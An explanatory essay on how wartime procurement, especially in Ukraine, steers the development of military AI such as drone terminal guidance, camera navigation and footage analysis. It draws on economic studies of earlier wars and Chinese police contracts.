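# How wartime procurement steers which AI capabilities get built

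## What is wartime procurement, and how could it steer AI?

Procurement is how a state decides what to buy, tests it, contracts for it and pays for it. In wartime, this happens while soldiers are using up the goods and an enemy is working out how to counter them. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, armies have increasingly bought products that use artificial intelligence, such as software that recognises vehicles in video feeds or sorts intelligence for commanders. A big buyer in a hurry can change what engineers work on, or it can buy what they have already made for other customers. The two look much alike from outside, and telling them apart takes some background on how armies buy and how economists think about invention.

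### How a state buys weapons

Procurement ordinarily begins with a requirement, the buyer's written statement of what a product must do. Firms compete to meet it, the buyer tests what they offer and signs a contract, and the product reaches the troops some years later. *Defense Acquisitions* (Schwartz, 2010), a guide to the American procedure for members of Congress, describes a "system of systems" in which one part sets requirements, another allocates money and a third handles acquisition. In the updated guide (Schwartz, 2014), acquisition includes design, engineering, testing, upkeep and disposal, so an office can spend years acquiring a weapon before any soldier has one.

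The Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the yearly review by Congress's audit office. This is partly because their requirements prescribe too much. In what GAO calls linear development, officials fix the requirements at the start and then check for compliance. In iterative development, the requirements change as the product's capabilities become clear, and users judge each version. The Pentagon has quicker routes, including one meant to finish within five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered that route between 2018 and 2025 brought technologies that were not ready. An augmented-reality headset for infantry had still delivered no operational capability after three attempts in eight years, GAO reported in June 2026.

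Delays like these are bad for any weapon and worse for AI, because a model that was current when someone wrote the requirement will be several generations old at delivery. The House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary* makes the general complaint that by the time a new system arrives, the threat has changed and the technology is out of date. The fiscal year 2026 defence act it summarises sets up a requirements process in which the Pentagon asks industry for solutions instead of prescribing a design. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth had already abolished the Pentagon's joint system for validating requirements, as Defense Daily reported in *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process*.

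### What war changes

Wartime procurement differs from peacetime procurement most obviously in its urgency. In 2023 Ukraine's defence ministry set up an accelerator to cut the time for bringing equipment into service from over two years to about 45 days, according to *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The 45 days were a target, and CSIS gives no measured average. Wartime procurement also involves larger volumes. Ukrainian companies produced more than two million small attack drones in 2024, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri that draws on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers.

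War also makes flawed products more acceptable. In peacetime, an official may face an inquiry for buying a flawed product, but usually not for continuing to study the options. At the front, soldiers die when they have nothing to use, so a cheap drone that often misses can still be worth having. The army also learns very quickly whether a product works. Engineers from private firms work in workshops near the front or inside military units, where they watch their systems perform. Executives told CSIS that Russian forces once took a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation, but by 2024 might need only two or three days. Those are the impressions of people selling defence technology, but a requirement fixed for ten years would be useless even against an enemy that adapted much more slowly.

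Governments still have limited budgets in wartime. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that Ukraine's government can afford only about a third of what its domestic arms industry could produce. Many firms with a working product therefore get no orders, which gives the state's choices a lot of influence.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through its onboard camera, often as a single-use weapon. Electronic warfare (EW) means jamming or deceiving radio and satellite signals, and defending against such interference. Kostiuk and colleagues write that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and more than 70% by 2025, though this is best treated as a rough estimate because it rests on an interview with a frontline drone commander. Since most of these drones depend on a radio link, jamming became the standard defence. Jamming also works on expensive weapons.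 According to the same study, the accuracy of one American guided artillery shell fell from 70% before Russian jamming to 6% when the jamming peaked in 2023. One answer to jamming is terminal guidance, software that keeps a drone on a chosen target during the last part of its flight even if the link fails.

### The amount of invention and its direction

A war may increase the total amount of invention by bringing in money and people, or it may leave the total unchanged and shift the direction of invention, meaning the problems inventors work on. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, illustrates the difference with the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, whose advances led both to synthetic fertiliser and to the mass production of more powerful explosives. Ukraine is a smaller example. Before 2022, its AI firms were known for products such as Snapchat's face-altering filters and a synthetic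 young voice for a *Star Wars* series. CSIS found that after the invasion, many people in the technology sector who had done defence work as volunteers on the side made it their main occupation.

Acemoglu's model has scientists choosing between two technologies. Market size, the price of inputs, markups (the gap between price and cost) and regulation decide where they go. The output of new ideas in a technology is

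N = η × S^(1/(1−δ))

where S is the number of scientists working on it, η is their productivity and δ, which runs from 0 up to just below 1, captures how far work in a field makes more work in it fruitful. If δ is 0, twice the scientists give twice the ideas. If δ is one half, they give four times as many. In the version of the model that runs over time, past advances in a field make later ones easier, so a buyer who moves engineers into a field for a few years could leave it ahead long after the buying stops. How strong that effect is for weapons remains open, since Acemoglu estimates the model on industrial automation, medicine and cars.

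In economics, demand pull means that inventors work on a problem because someone will pay for the solution, while technology push means that a breakthrough makes new products possible and the uses follow. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, looked for both in 307 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012, using patents and the flow of goods between industries. There was clear evidence of technology push, as advances in supplying industries went with more innovation and faster growth in the industries that used them. Growth in demand did not have a matching effect. This does not settle the military case, because patents are a poor record of how technology spreads and gets used, and civilian manufacturing has no customer with needs as urgent as those of an army under attack. But it is a reason not to assume that buyers will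 get whatever technology they are willing to fund.

The two forces also interact. Hötte cites work on the chemical industry in which breakthroughs created markets, and those markets then prompted a stream of smaller improvements. That pattern would fit AI rather well. *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies* (Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona, 2012) reviews the most influential articles on the subject and finds a clearer role for demand than Hötte does, though that role depends on firms having the competence to match a technology to the demand.

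### Five channels

The simplest way for a military to steer AI is through the **quantity it orders**. Suppose a drone costs $500 and one in five hits its target, so that each hit costs $2,500. Software that doubles the hit rate is then worth at most $500 per drone. These numbers are invented, but real purchases have the same kind of ceiling. An army that buys drones by the million creates a huge market for guidance that is good enough at that price, and almost none for a better system that costs ten times as much. The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025 under the defence department's new name, relies on the same mechanism when it promises companies "bigger, longer deals" so that they will invest in capacity.

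The **price and form of the contract** matter separately from the quantity bought. CSIS reports that Ukraine raised its cap on drone makers' profits from 1% to 25%. In Acemoglu's terms, this is a change in the markup, and it should draw firms in. The form affects which firms bid. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they liked the Pentagon as a customer but disliked its contracts. They wanted quick awards and room to revise the product, and fixed requirements put them off. These stated preferences are better evidence of which firms might bid than of what those firms would build. A contract can also set what the buyer may do with a model, which matters more to AI suppliers than to makers of shells.

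Procurement also steers AI through the **test a product must pass**. A guidance system that works well on a test range without jamming may fail under jamming, and developers will focus on whichever conditions decide the sale. Peacetime testing usually happens before the purchase, but in Ukraine results at the front also count. Units there earn credits called ePoints for verified results and spend them on a market run by Brave1, the state's defence-innovation cluster. The American strategy includes both more testing capacity and a readiness to buy equipment that does not meet every requirement. This readiness weakens the written requirements and leaves more to whoever judges the demonstration.

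**Access to data** is the channel most specific to AI, because models learn from examples and the state may hold examples that nobody can buy. The best evidence comes from Chinese police contracts. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, compared facial-recognition firms whose public-security contracts gave them access to plenty of surveillance video with firms whose contracts gave them little. The firms with more data later developed substantially more commercial software. Since both groups had won government work, the gap suggests that the data mattered, not just the money or prestige. However, the buyers were police forces in peacetime, and battlefield images may be less useful for civilian products than images of faces.

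The last channel is the **signal to investors**, which can work before the state has bought anything. If venture capitalists believe that armies will want autonomous drones, they will fund companies that make them, and engineers will join those companies for the pay. The U.S. Department of War plans regular meetings with private equity and venture capital firms to explain what it needs, and lists guaranteed purchases among its tools. These are stated intentions, and investors can misread a signal or invest more than it justifies.

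### Three kinds of AI

"Military AI" covers products with very different customers, so the five channels should affect some more than others. At one end are small vision models that run on board a machine and recognise or follow things in a camera image. They have to be cheap and fast. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that the simplest track contrast in the image and need no training, while more advanced ones learn to tell one type of object from another. An army can be nearly the whole market for such a model, and it also controls the footage, so orders, tests and data should all have a strong effect.

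Decision-support systems sort intelligence and propose targets or plans to a human commander. DELTA, Ukraine's digital battlefield-awareness system, has gained such functions, and the American data company Palantir sells other decision-support systems. Quantity matters little for software that a whole army shares. The software depends more on a connection to the army's own data feeds and a long relationship with its users, so contract form and data access ought to matter most. Payment may not matter at all at first, since Palantir gave its software to Ukraine free of charge.

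Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind the well-known chatbots. Their developers, the frontier laboratories, earn most of their money from civilian customers and would train large models even if no defence ministry bought them. A military buyer might get a special version or different terms of use without changing what the underlying model can do. At least through 2025, the frontline uses that Kostiuk and colleagues describe were mostly narrow functions such as target tracking and route correction.

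### Steering, or only adopting

Procurement steers AI if a capability appears earlier, in greater quantity or in a different form than it would have without the military buyer. The rival explanation, that armies only adopt what commercial progress has made cheap, has considerable support. Bowne points out that civilian industry funds and advances most AI, whereas defence establishments were behind many earlier military technologies. Ukraine's first drones in 2022 were largely Chinese consumer models, and CSIS found that the government focused on adopting commercial AI quickly rather than developing its own. On this view, the war determined where the technology was used but had little effect on whether it was developed.

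Both accounts can be right about the same product. A drone's method for recognising a truck may come from civilian research, while the version that keeps working after jamming cuts the link to its operator exists because an army needed it. Evidence of steering therefore has to be about the part that changed. It is strongest when the feature has few civilian customers and appeared after the orders, or at least after the need became clear.

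A military buyer can push for a solution to a problem and get one that contains no AI. Ukraine and Russia both wanted drones that jamming could not stop, and one result, used on a large scale from 2024, was a drone controlled through a long fibre-optic cable. Military need can also produce software without procurement. Volunteers started DELTA in 2016, in direct contact with frontline troops, and the ministry took it over only in 2023. Dzvin, the official system that promised similar capabilities, ran into bureaucracy and corruption, and a range of military officials told CSIS that it was now irrelevant. If soldiers and engineers who talk to each other would have produced the same software anyway, the state's order explains its scale but perhaps not the idea behind it.

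Nobody can observe how AI would have developed since 2022 without the war. The closest substitute is to find cases where military demand rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the state of the technology, and check whether inventors changed what they worked on. Economists have tried to do this with earlier wars.

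## Do buyers change what inventors work on?

Buyers changed what inventors worked on during the American Civil War, at least for artificial limbs. About 35,000 Union soldiers survived the war with an amputation, and the government paid for their replacement arms and legs. World War I left around 300,000 veterans worldwide with amputations, and American makers met a good part of that demand too, but on different terms. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, compared what inventors did in the two wars. Their study is the closest economists have come to testing whether the way a government buys changes what people invent.

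### Artificial limbs in two wars

Patent records give an invention's field and date, but not whether its inventor was trying to make the product cheaper or more comfortable. Clemens and Rogers therefore read about 1,200 patents, for limbs and for other medical and mechanical devices, and noted which traits each one emphasised. Three traits concerned production: low cost, simple construction and adjustability, meaning that a factory could make a standard limb and fit it to the wearer afterwards. Others concerned the user, such as comfort and "appliances", the attachments that let a wearer weld or do woodwork. They then trained a machine-learning model on these readings and applied it to 745,558 patents from 1840 to 1940, of which only 814 were for artificial limbs. The rest show how invention in general was changing.

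To measure the volume of invention, they compared limb patents with patents in other fields, before and during each war. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(patents) = field effect + period effect + β × (limbs in wartime)

The field effect absorbs lasting differences between fields, and the period effect absorbs anything that raised or lowered patenting everywhere. The remainder, β, is the extra growth in limb patents during the war. It was 0.95 for the two wars together, so patenting was about 2.6 times (e^0.95) the level expected from the other fields. The ratio was about 3.4 for the Civil War and 2 for World War I. No other field in the comparison grew as much during the Civil War. Britain had no rise in limb patents in the 1860s, when it was at peace, but had a large one during World War I. Spain stayed out of both wars and had no rise in either.

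New firms appeared along with the new patents, which suggests that the patents were more than paperwork. The 1860 census counted five makers of artificial limbs, and by 1865 there were at least 17. Clemens and Rogers estimate that the government's purchases raised the industry's yearly revenue to about 2.7 times its pre-war level. By that estimate, a 1% increase in revenue went with slightly more than a 1% increase in patents, an elasticity slightly above one. That is a stronger response than economists usually find for slow changes in the size of medical markets.

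The direction of invention changed too, and the terms of purchase help explain why. The Union government paid a fixed $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm, and it barred makers from charging veterans extra. Census figures imply that before the war a leg cost about $100 to make and an arm about $75. (One leading manufacturer told the government that his legs cost $150, but he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.) With those costs, a firm lost money on every limb until it found a cheaper way to make one, and after that it kept whatever it saved. The average share of limb patents that emphasised a production trait rose from 16% to about 35%.

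In World War I the same average rose by only about 7 percentage points. The usual government contract at that time was cost-plus, which repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee, so a firm that saves a dollar receives a dollar less. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Clemens and Rogers have no records of the terms on which governments bought limbs in that war and infer them from the contracts that were common. The two wars were also fifty years apart and differed in many other ways.

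A comparison between arm and leg makers during the Civil War avoids some of this difficulty. The fixed price covered about three quarters of the pre-war cost of a leg but only two thirds of the cost of an arm, so arm makers were under more pressure to cut costs. Their patents shifted further towards production, and towards low cost in particular. There were only 87 limb patents in the five years around 1865, and Clemens and Rogers call the result suggestive. They also consider whether makers sought savings simply because a young technology was maturing. Against this, the leading pre-war manufacturer had held patents since 1846, and the emphasis on production had been steady through the 1850s before it jumped.

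The two wars also differed in who chose the limbs. In the Civil War, a board of physicians approved limbs for the Union's list, and each soldier picked a maker from it. By World War I, army doctors largely made the choice. They wanted veterans back at work, and some prescribed "pounding" the stump on a hard surface to toughen it. The share of limb patents that emphasised comfort rose by 15 percentage points in the Civil War and fell by 12 in World War I, when work attachments became more common. The evidence on attachments is weaker in the American patents than in the British ones, and Clemens and Rogers coded that trait by keyword alone, after a referee pointed it out. Still, both changes match what the people choosing the limbs wanted.

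Neither boom lasted. Limb patents fell to 27 in the five years around 1869, and when the government later offered Union veterans a replacement limb or cash, the overwhelming majority took the cash. Clemens and Rogers suspect that the limbs were still not very good. If so, the government got many more inventions of roughly the kind it was paying for, but not a limb that most veterans wanted.

### Police contracts and facial recognition

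A limb maker could sell its cheaper leg to civilian amputees, but the government's order led to little else. AI may be different, because a firm can reuse the data and trained models from one contract in other products. The Chinese police contracts studied by Beraja and colleagues are a test of this.

They started with 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched these to the register where Chinese firms must record new software and major upgrades. A neural network trained on 13,000 hand-labelled products sorted the software into products for government, commercial customers and general use. One 2018 contract, from a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

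The economists could not see how much data each firm received, so they used the number of high-resolution surveillance cameras per person that the local government had already bought as a proxy. They called police contracts data-rich if the prefecture had more cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce otherwise.

The comparison, which economists call triple differences, then goes like this:

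1. For each firm, count the software products it had released before its first police contract and at intervals afterwards.
2. Subtract the change that other firms saw over the same period, which removes growth common to the whole industry.
3. Compare the remaining gain for firms whose first contract was data-rich with the gain for firms whose first contract was data-scarce.

After three years, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than the first two steps would predict, and firms with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products is the estimated effect of the extra data, or about 20% of what the firms had produced before their contracts. The gain in government software was larger, at 2.9 products or 52%.

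The 5.8 products are weaker evidence than the gap of 1.9 between the two groups. Any police contract brings money and prestige. Firms may also win their first contract just when they are about to grow anyway, which would inflate the number of products in both groups but not the gap between them.

The gap could still have another cause. Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, though their output was not growing any faster before the contracts. In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, a commentary on an earlier draft, Bombardini (2021) asked whether police forces with many cameras might pick firms with better growth prospects. The published version controls for each firm's age, capital, funding and earlier output, and the estimate barely changes, but this cannot rule out that officials saw promise that no database recorded. Bombardini also doubted the use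 of cameras per person to measure how much data a contract offers. By that measure, a city of 2.9 million people with 50,000 cameras would count as richer in data than one of 10.6 million with 100,000, although the larger city presumably records more faces. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman prefer cameras per person because a dense network captures the same face repeatedly, which helps in training. They get much the same result using the total number of cameras.

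The neural network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time. Since police contracts also led to more government software, some of the apparent commercial gain could be mislabelled government products. The result holds among products that the network classified with more confidence, so mislabelling probably does not explain all of it. But the result is based on the number of products, so a commercial product that nobody bought counts as much as a useful one.

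Police data, and the models trained on them, seem to have been useful in their own right to firms selling to shops. Firms with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and transmitting data, so they may have learned to handle large datasets. But this does not seem to explain the commercial result, which hardly changed after controlling for how much of this software a firm had made before its contract. Beraja and colleagues point out that the limb makers specialised in what the government was buying, whereas facial recognition contracts also led to products that the police had never ordered.

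### The research contracts of World War II

Neither study shows what happens decades later. The best case for that is the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised American civilian research for the armed forces in World War II. Its staff worked with military officers to identify problems, found scientists and firms to solve them, and helped get the results into production. From 1940 to 1945, OSRD and its predecessor signed more than 2,200 research contracts, worth over $9 billion in today's money. At the height of the war, the government was paying for the research behind almost one in eight American patents.

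Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected all of these contracts and the patents that resulted. They divided the United States into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then tracked total patenting from 1930 to 1970 to see whether it grew faster in clusters with a higher share.

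Before the war, patenting was not growing faster in the clusters that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) later funded than in other clusters. In the funded clusters it jumped during the war, fell back when the war ended, and took off in the 1950s. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding. In Middlesex County, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and then dropped to about their old level. The effect would have seemed over in 1947, but by 1965 these patents were at more than ten times their old level.

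Gross and Sampat found a similar effect in clusters with little government-funded invention after the war, so continued Pentagon funding of the same research during the Cold War does not seem to explain it. Patents that built directly on OSRD inventions do not account for it, and the firms that had held the contracts mostly do not either. Other firms moved in from elsewhere or started up nearby, and they cited one another's work more often. This fits Acemoglu's model, in which work in a field makes further work in that field more fruitful, so a temporary push can have permanent effects.

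The mix of fields in which Americans invented also changed. After the war, American patenting in the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily was over 40% higher than the pattern in Britain and France would predict, and electronics and communications gained the most. Because the comparison is between fields within each country, Europe's general poverty after the war cannot explain the difference, although damage specific to European electronics firms might.

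OSRD sought the contractors who could produce results fastest, and almost half its money went to three universities. The long-run growth came entirely from counties that had been among the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s. These counties had not been pulling away from the others before the war, so their existing strength does not explain the later growth, but the contracts evidently worked only where invention was already strong. Some of the growth may also have displaced patenting elsewhere, because patenting fell in clusters that had received only a little OSRD money.

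A more basic limitation is that OSRD mostly bought research, whereas the Union government bought finished limbs. OSRD's success shows that an army can redirect invention by stating problems and paying people to work on them. It is much weaker evidence that ordering large quantities of a finished product will have the same lasting effect, and the limb makers' experience suggests that it will not. Gross and Sampat argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2020) that parts of OSRD's approach remain relevant in crises, but they warn against generalising too freely. In a 2024 American Economic Association interview with both of them, *The roots of US innovation clusters*, Sampat describes OSRD as probably the biggest single shock to federal research funding in US history, and Ukraine's government has far less to spend.

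### What carries over to wartime AI

The limb study applies best to the small vision models that run on drones, where the army dominates the market and pays little per unit, as the Union did for artificial limbs. Engineers would probably respond by making the software run on cheaper chips and cameras. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the savings have to come from cheaper hardware and from less work adapting a model to each new drone. A profit cap like Ukraine's for drone makers may weaken the incentive to cut costs. If the state measures profit as a percentage of cost, a firm already at the cap gains nothing by cutting its costs, much as under a cost-plus contract.

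If a military contract raises an AI company's revenue by 2%, an elasticity of one predicts about 2% more invention, too small an increase to notice. The same contract might double the revenue of a start-up that sells only to the army. The elasticity is only a rough guide, since it comes from one small industry in the 1860s, but it suggests that military orders should matter much less to a frontier laboratory than to a maker of drone guidance.

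Whether soldiers or officials choose the equipment should matter for military AI too. Where frontline units pick their own, as Ukrainian units do with their ePoints, developers have reason to work on what operators notice, such as ease of use. A ministry that buys centrally may care more about price or compatibility with other systems. Unlike artificial legs, though, drone software has to work against an enemy who studies it, so a feature that sold well last year may be worthless now, whoever chose it.

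The Chinese result may carry over less well because battlefield images have fewer civilian uses than images of faces, although skills in labelling poor images and running models on weak hardware might transfer. The buyer's rules also matter. Bombardini asked whether the Chinese government restricted what firms could do with contract data, and an army has stronger reasons than a police force to impose such limits. Ukraine's data platforms will have a wider commercial effect only if firms are allowed to reuse the models they train there. A study of US Air Force small-business contracts is a closer match for defence start-ups in peacetime than any of these cases.

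For some time, patents will be a poor guide to what inventors are working on in the present war. In the fields that Clemens and Rogers examined, the average wait between filing and grant has been more than three years in the 21st century, compared with about one in their historical data. Much military software will never appear in a patent, and governments can keep the rest secret. Gross, in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered kept secret in World War II. Firms that received many such orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Later inventors were also less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for long. Secrecy can therefore change what inventors work on as well as conceal it, so a fall in patents may mean that firms have left a field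 or only that they have stopped publishing.

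## What did the war in Ukraine need from AI?

Patents will not show for years what inventors worked on during this war, but we can already compare the problems soldiers faced with the products engineers built. Most of Ukraine's military demand for AI came from five problems. Each also had solutions that needed little or no AI, and an army under attack buys whichever solution works first.

| Problem | What AI could offer | What else could help |
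|---|---|---|
| Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone | Terminal guidance | A fibre-optic cable, or a change of frequency |
| Jamming or false signals disrupt satellite navigation | Navigation by camera | Inertial sensors, which measure the drone's own movement |
| Drones film more than people can watch | Automatic detection of vehicles and troops | More analysts |
| Russia launches hundreds of attack drones in a night | Interceptor drones that steer themselves | Guns, missiles and remotely piloted interceptors |
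| The army has too few soldiers | Self-driving ground robots, or one operator for several drones | Ground robots that people drive remotely |

### Jammed links and lost satellite signals

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, spent six months with an FPV drone team in eastern Ukraine from late 2024 and left "a bit disillusioned", as Axe recounts in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). Jajcay complained that jamming so easily broke the link between drone and pilot. Hills and buildings can break it too, often just before the drone reaches its target.

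With terminal guidance, the pilot flies to the area, marks a target on the screen and hands control to the software for the last few hundred metres (400 to 500 for one Ukrainian module, according to RBC-Ukraine). The software finds the target again in each new camera image and corrects the course, so the drone no longer needs the radio link. Keeping track of the right object is the difficult part. Early modules often lost a vehicle that passed behind an obstacle and treated it as a new object when it reappeared, according to a March 2026 report by KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics. More advanced modules can recognise it as the same vehicle.

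Autonomous navigation seems to make drone strikes much more likely to succeed. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) concludes that it raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a hit takes 1/p drones on average, or about 6.7 drones at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. This roughly matches CSIS's finding that units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But these figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, and a controlled trial might show a smaller gain.

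The head of The Fourth Law, the company behind the module in RBC-Ukraine's report, told UNITED24 Media that the module made strikes two to four times as effective while adding 10% to the cost. On those numbers, the cost per hit would fall by between 45% and about 73%. The company sells the module, so its estimate may be too high, but even half that gain would be attractive to an army that buys millions of drones.

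This price pressure affected the AI's design. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers trained small models on small datasets, so that the models would run on cheap chips and engineers could update them quickly. Many started from open-source vision software, so the basic ability to recognise a vehicle came largely from civilian research. The software also reduced the need for skilled pilots. Soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

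The problem for drones on longer flights is knowing where they are. In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains that software compares the ground below the drone with maps loaded before take-off, by day or night. It looks for features such as roads, rivers and the shape of the land, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). The camera needs no satellite signal that the enemy could jam or fake. A related method, visual odometry, estimates how far the drone has moved from the way the ground shifts between images. Small errors add up over a long flight, but matching the images with the stored map can correct them.

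Snow can make a familiar landscape look quite different, and a navigation model trained on too little snowy terrain may get lost. In *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Brian Streem, head of the navigation company Vermeer, told Euromaidan Press that the neural network was one piece alongside "35 other things that need to work well".

### Too much video

Drones supply 86% of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews with soldiers, manufacturers and other specialists. All that footage has to be reviewed, and software does this in three steps, which KSE Institute describes as detection (finding something of interest), classification (deciding what it is, such as a person or a vehicle) and tracking (following it from image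 to image).

The defence ministry says its Avengers software detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in the video streams of DELTA, the army's battlefield-awareness system, and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal to the people who check the results. Someone also still has to find the other 30%. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press in spring 2026 that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see.

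CSIS nevertheless estimates that AI replaces 99% of human labour in tasks such as analysing drone footage. Both claims can be true if the software cuts many hours of video to a few minutes for people to watch. An army with too few analysts may accept missed vehicles to save that time, particularly if several drones film the same area and give the software more chances to detect them.

### Conventional code around a narrow model

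AI usually does only part of the work on board. KSE Institute calls the common design a "sandwich", with an AI model between layers of conventional code. Programmers write the rules that conventional code follows, whereas a neural network learns from examples and gives a probable answer. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Conventional code runs the mission and passes a camera image to the model.
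2. The model performs one narrow task, such as finding a vehicle or estimating the drone's position.
3. Conventional code checks the result and passes it on only if it meets the rules.

If a navigation model gives two positions for a small drone that are one second and five kilometres apart, a simple rule can reject the second, because no small drone flies that fast. But such rules catch only the errors that a programmer thought of. A convincing decoy tank in a plausible place would probably pass the check.

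KSE Institute explains the design by saying that AI is good at focused tasks but often fails when it has to manage a complex process from start to finish. A narrow model should also be easier to test and buy than a system that does everything. In practice, though, modules are hard to move between drones. Kostiuk and colleagues found that engineers tuned terminal-guidance modules to particular airframes and that soldiers could not swap them in the field. Some companies therefore sell the drone and its software together.

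### Mass raids and interceptors

Russia launched five times as many one-way attack drones at Ukraine in 2025 as in 2024, including about 5,100 in December alone, according to Ukrinform's *British intelligence* (2026). The best-known type is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now produces itself. Molloy puts its price at about $35,000, while an air-defence missile can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. An interceptor drone costs $1,000 to $5,000.

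Ukraine's market for interceptors began to develop actively only in 2025, KSE Institute reports. Ukraine produced 100,000 of them that year, according to Molloy, and the armed forces were receiving about 1,500 a day by early 2026. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) reported that interceptors accounted for around a third of the drones Ukraine brought down, at a time when its defences as a whole were stopping 87% of incoming drones. This is a strong case of military demand creating a product, since the raids came first and there is little civilian demand for interceptors.

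This is a weaker case for AI, because human pilots flew most of these interceptors. One of Molloy's interviewees, whose brigade used 14 types, said all the manufacturers were working on full autonomy but were "not there yet". The soldier wanted better radar first. In April 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a wider rollout of remote control, which lets pilots fly interceptors from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away. Remote control keeps pilots safe and lets a pilot in Lviv help defend Kharkiv, but each interceptor still needs a pilot.

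Large raids make that a serious constraint. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* points out that a person can engage only so many targets a minute, and an attacker can always send more. If software handles the pursuit after a person has chosen the target, the same crew can engage more drones. The ministry has begun expanding the use of autonomous interceptors after combat tests, according to Defence Industry Europe. The targets are also getting faster. Russia launched about 2,800 jet-powered drones in August 2026, eight times as many as in June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold*. Quicker guidance would help against these, but only on an interceptor fast enough to catch them.

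### Too few soldiers

Ukraine's leaders see drones as a possible solution to the army's shortage of soldiers, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. The officials whom CSIS interviewed said the central goal was to remove soldiers from direct combat. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled all of these machines remotely, so the attack kept soldiers out of danger but didn't necessarily require fewer of them.

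KSE Institute estimates that the output of ground robots grew about sixfold in 2025, to $252 million. Robots that carry supplies and wounded soldiers made up 61% of that output. Most robots still had a human driver or only limited autonomy when Kostiuk and colleagues did their research. Driving is harder to automate than flying because shelling keeps changing the ground, which changes the scenes a model has to learn.

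By October 2026, a ground robot in the Kharkiv sector had driven 93% of a 20-kilometre supply route by itself, with its operator taking over for only 1.4 kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Another system had already scanned the route with lasers to make a three-dimensional map. The battalion's commander said that the operator was becoming a dispatcher instead of a driver, and that the ultimate aim was for one person to supervise several vehicles. This was the regiment's first such mission, and the method probably works better on a regular supply road than on a route that nobody has been able to scan.

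Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer turns an operator's objective into instructions for several aerial drones. Units usually use it to fly three to eight at a time, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. The software eases the operator's work, but these groups are far smaller than the swarms of hundreds that military theorists describe.

### From experiments to large-scale use

Ukraine's purchases of AI drones started small. CSIS reports that in 2024 the army began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year.

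The sceptics therefore had a good case in June 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The report found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. In one video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" after almost two years of testing. Its drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. Ukraine also lacked investment, computing power and AI specialists.

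Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a fully AI-enabled drone. The institute excluded any drone that needed a person to pick out the target, so even very reliable terminal guidance would not meet its standard. But its claim about scale did not depend on that definition and was probably right at the time.

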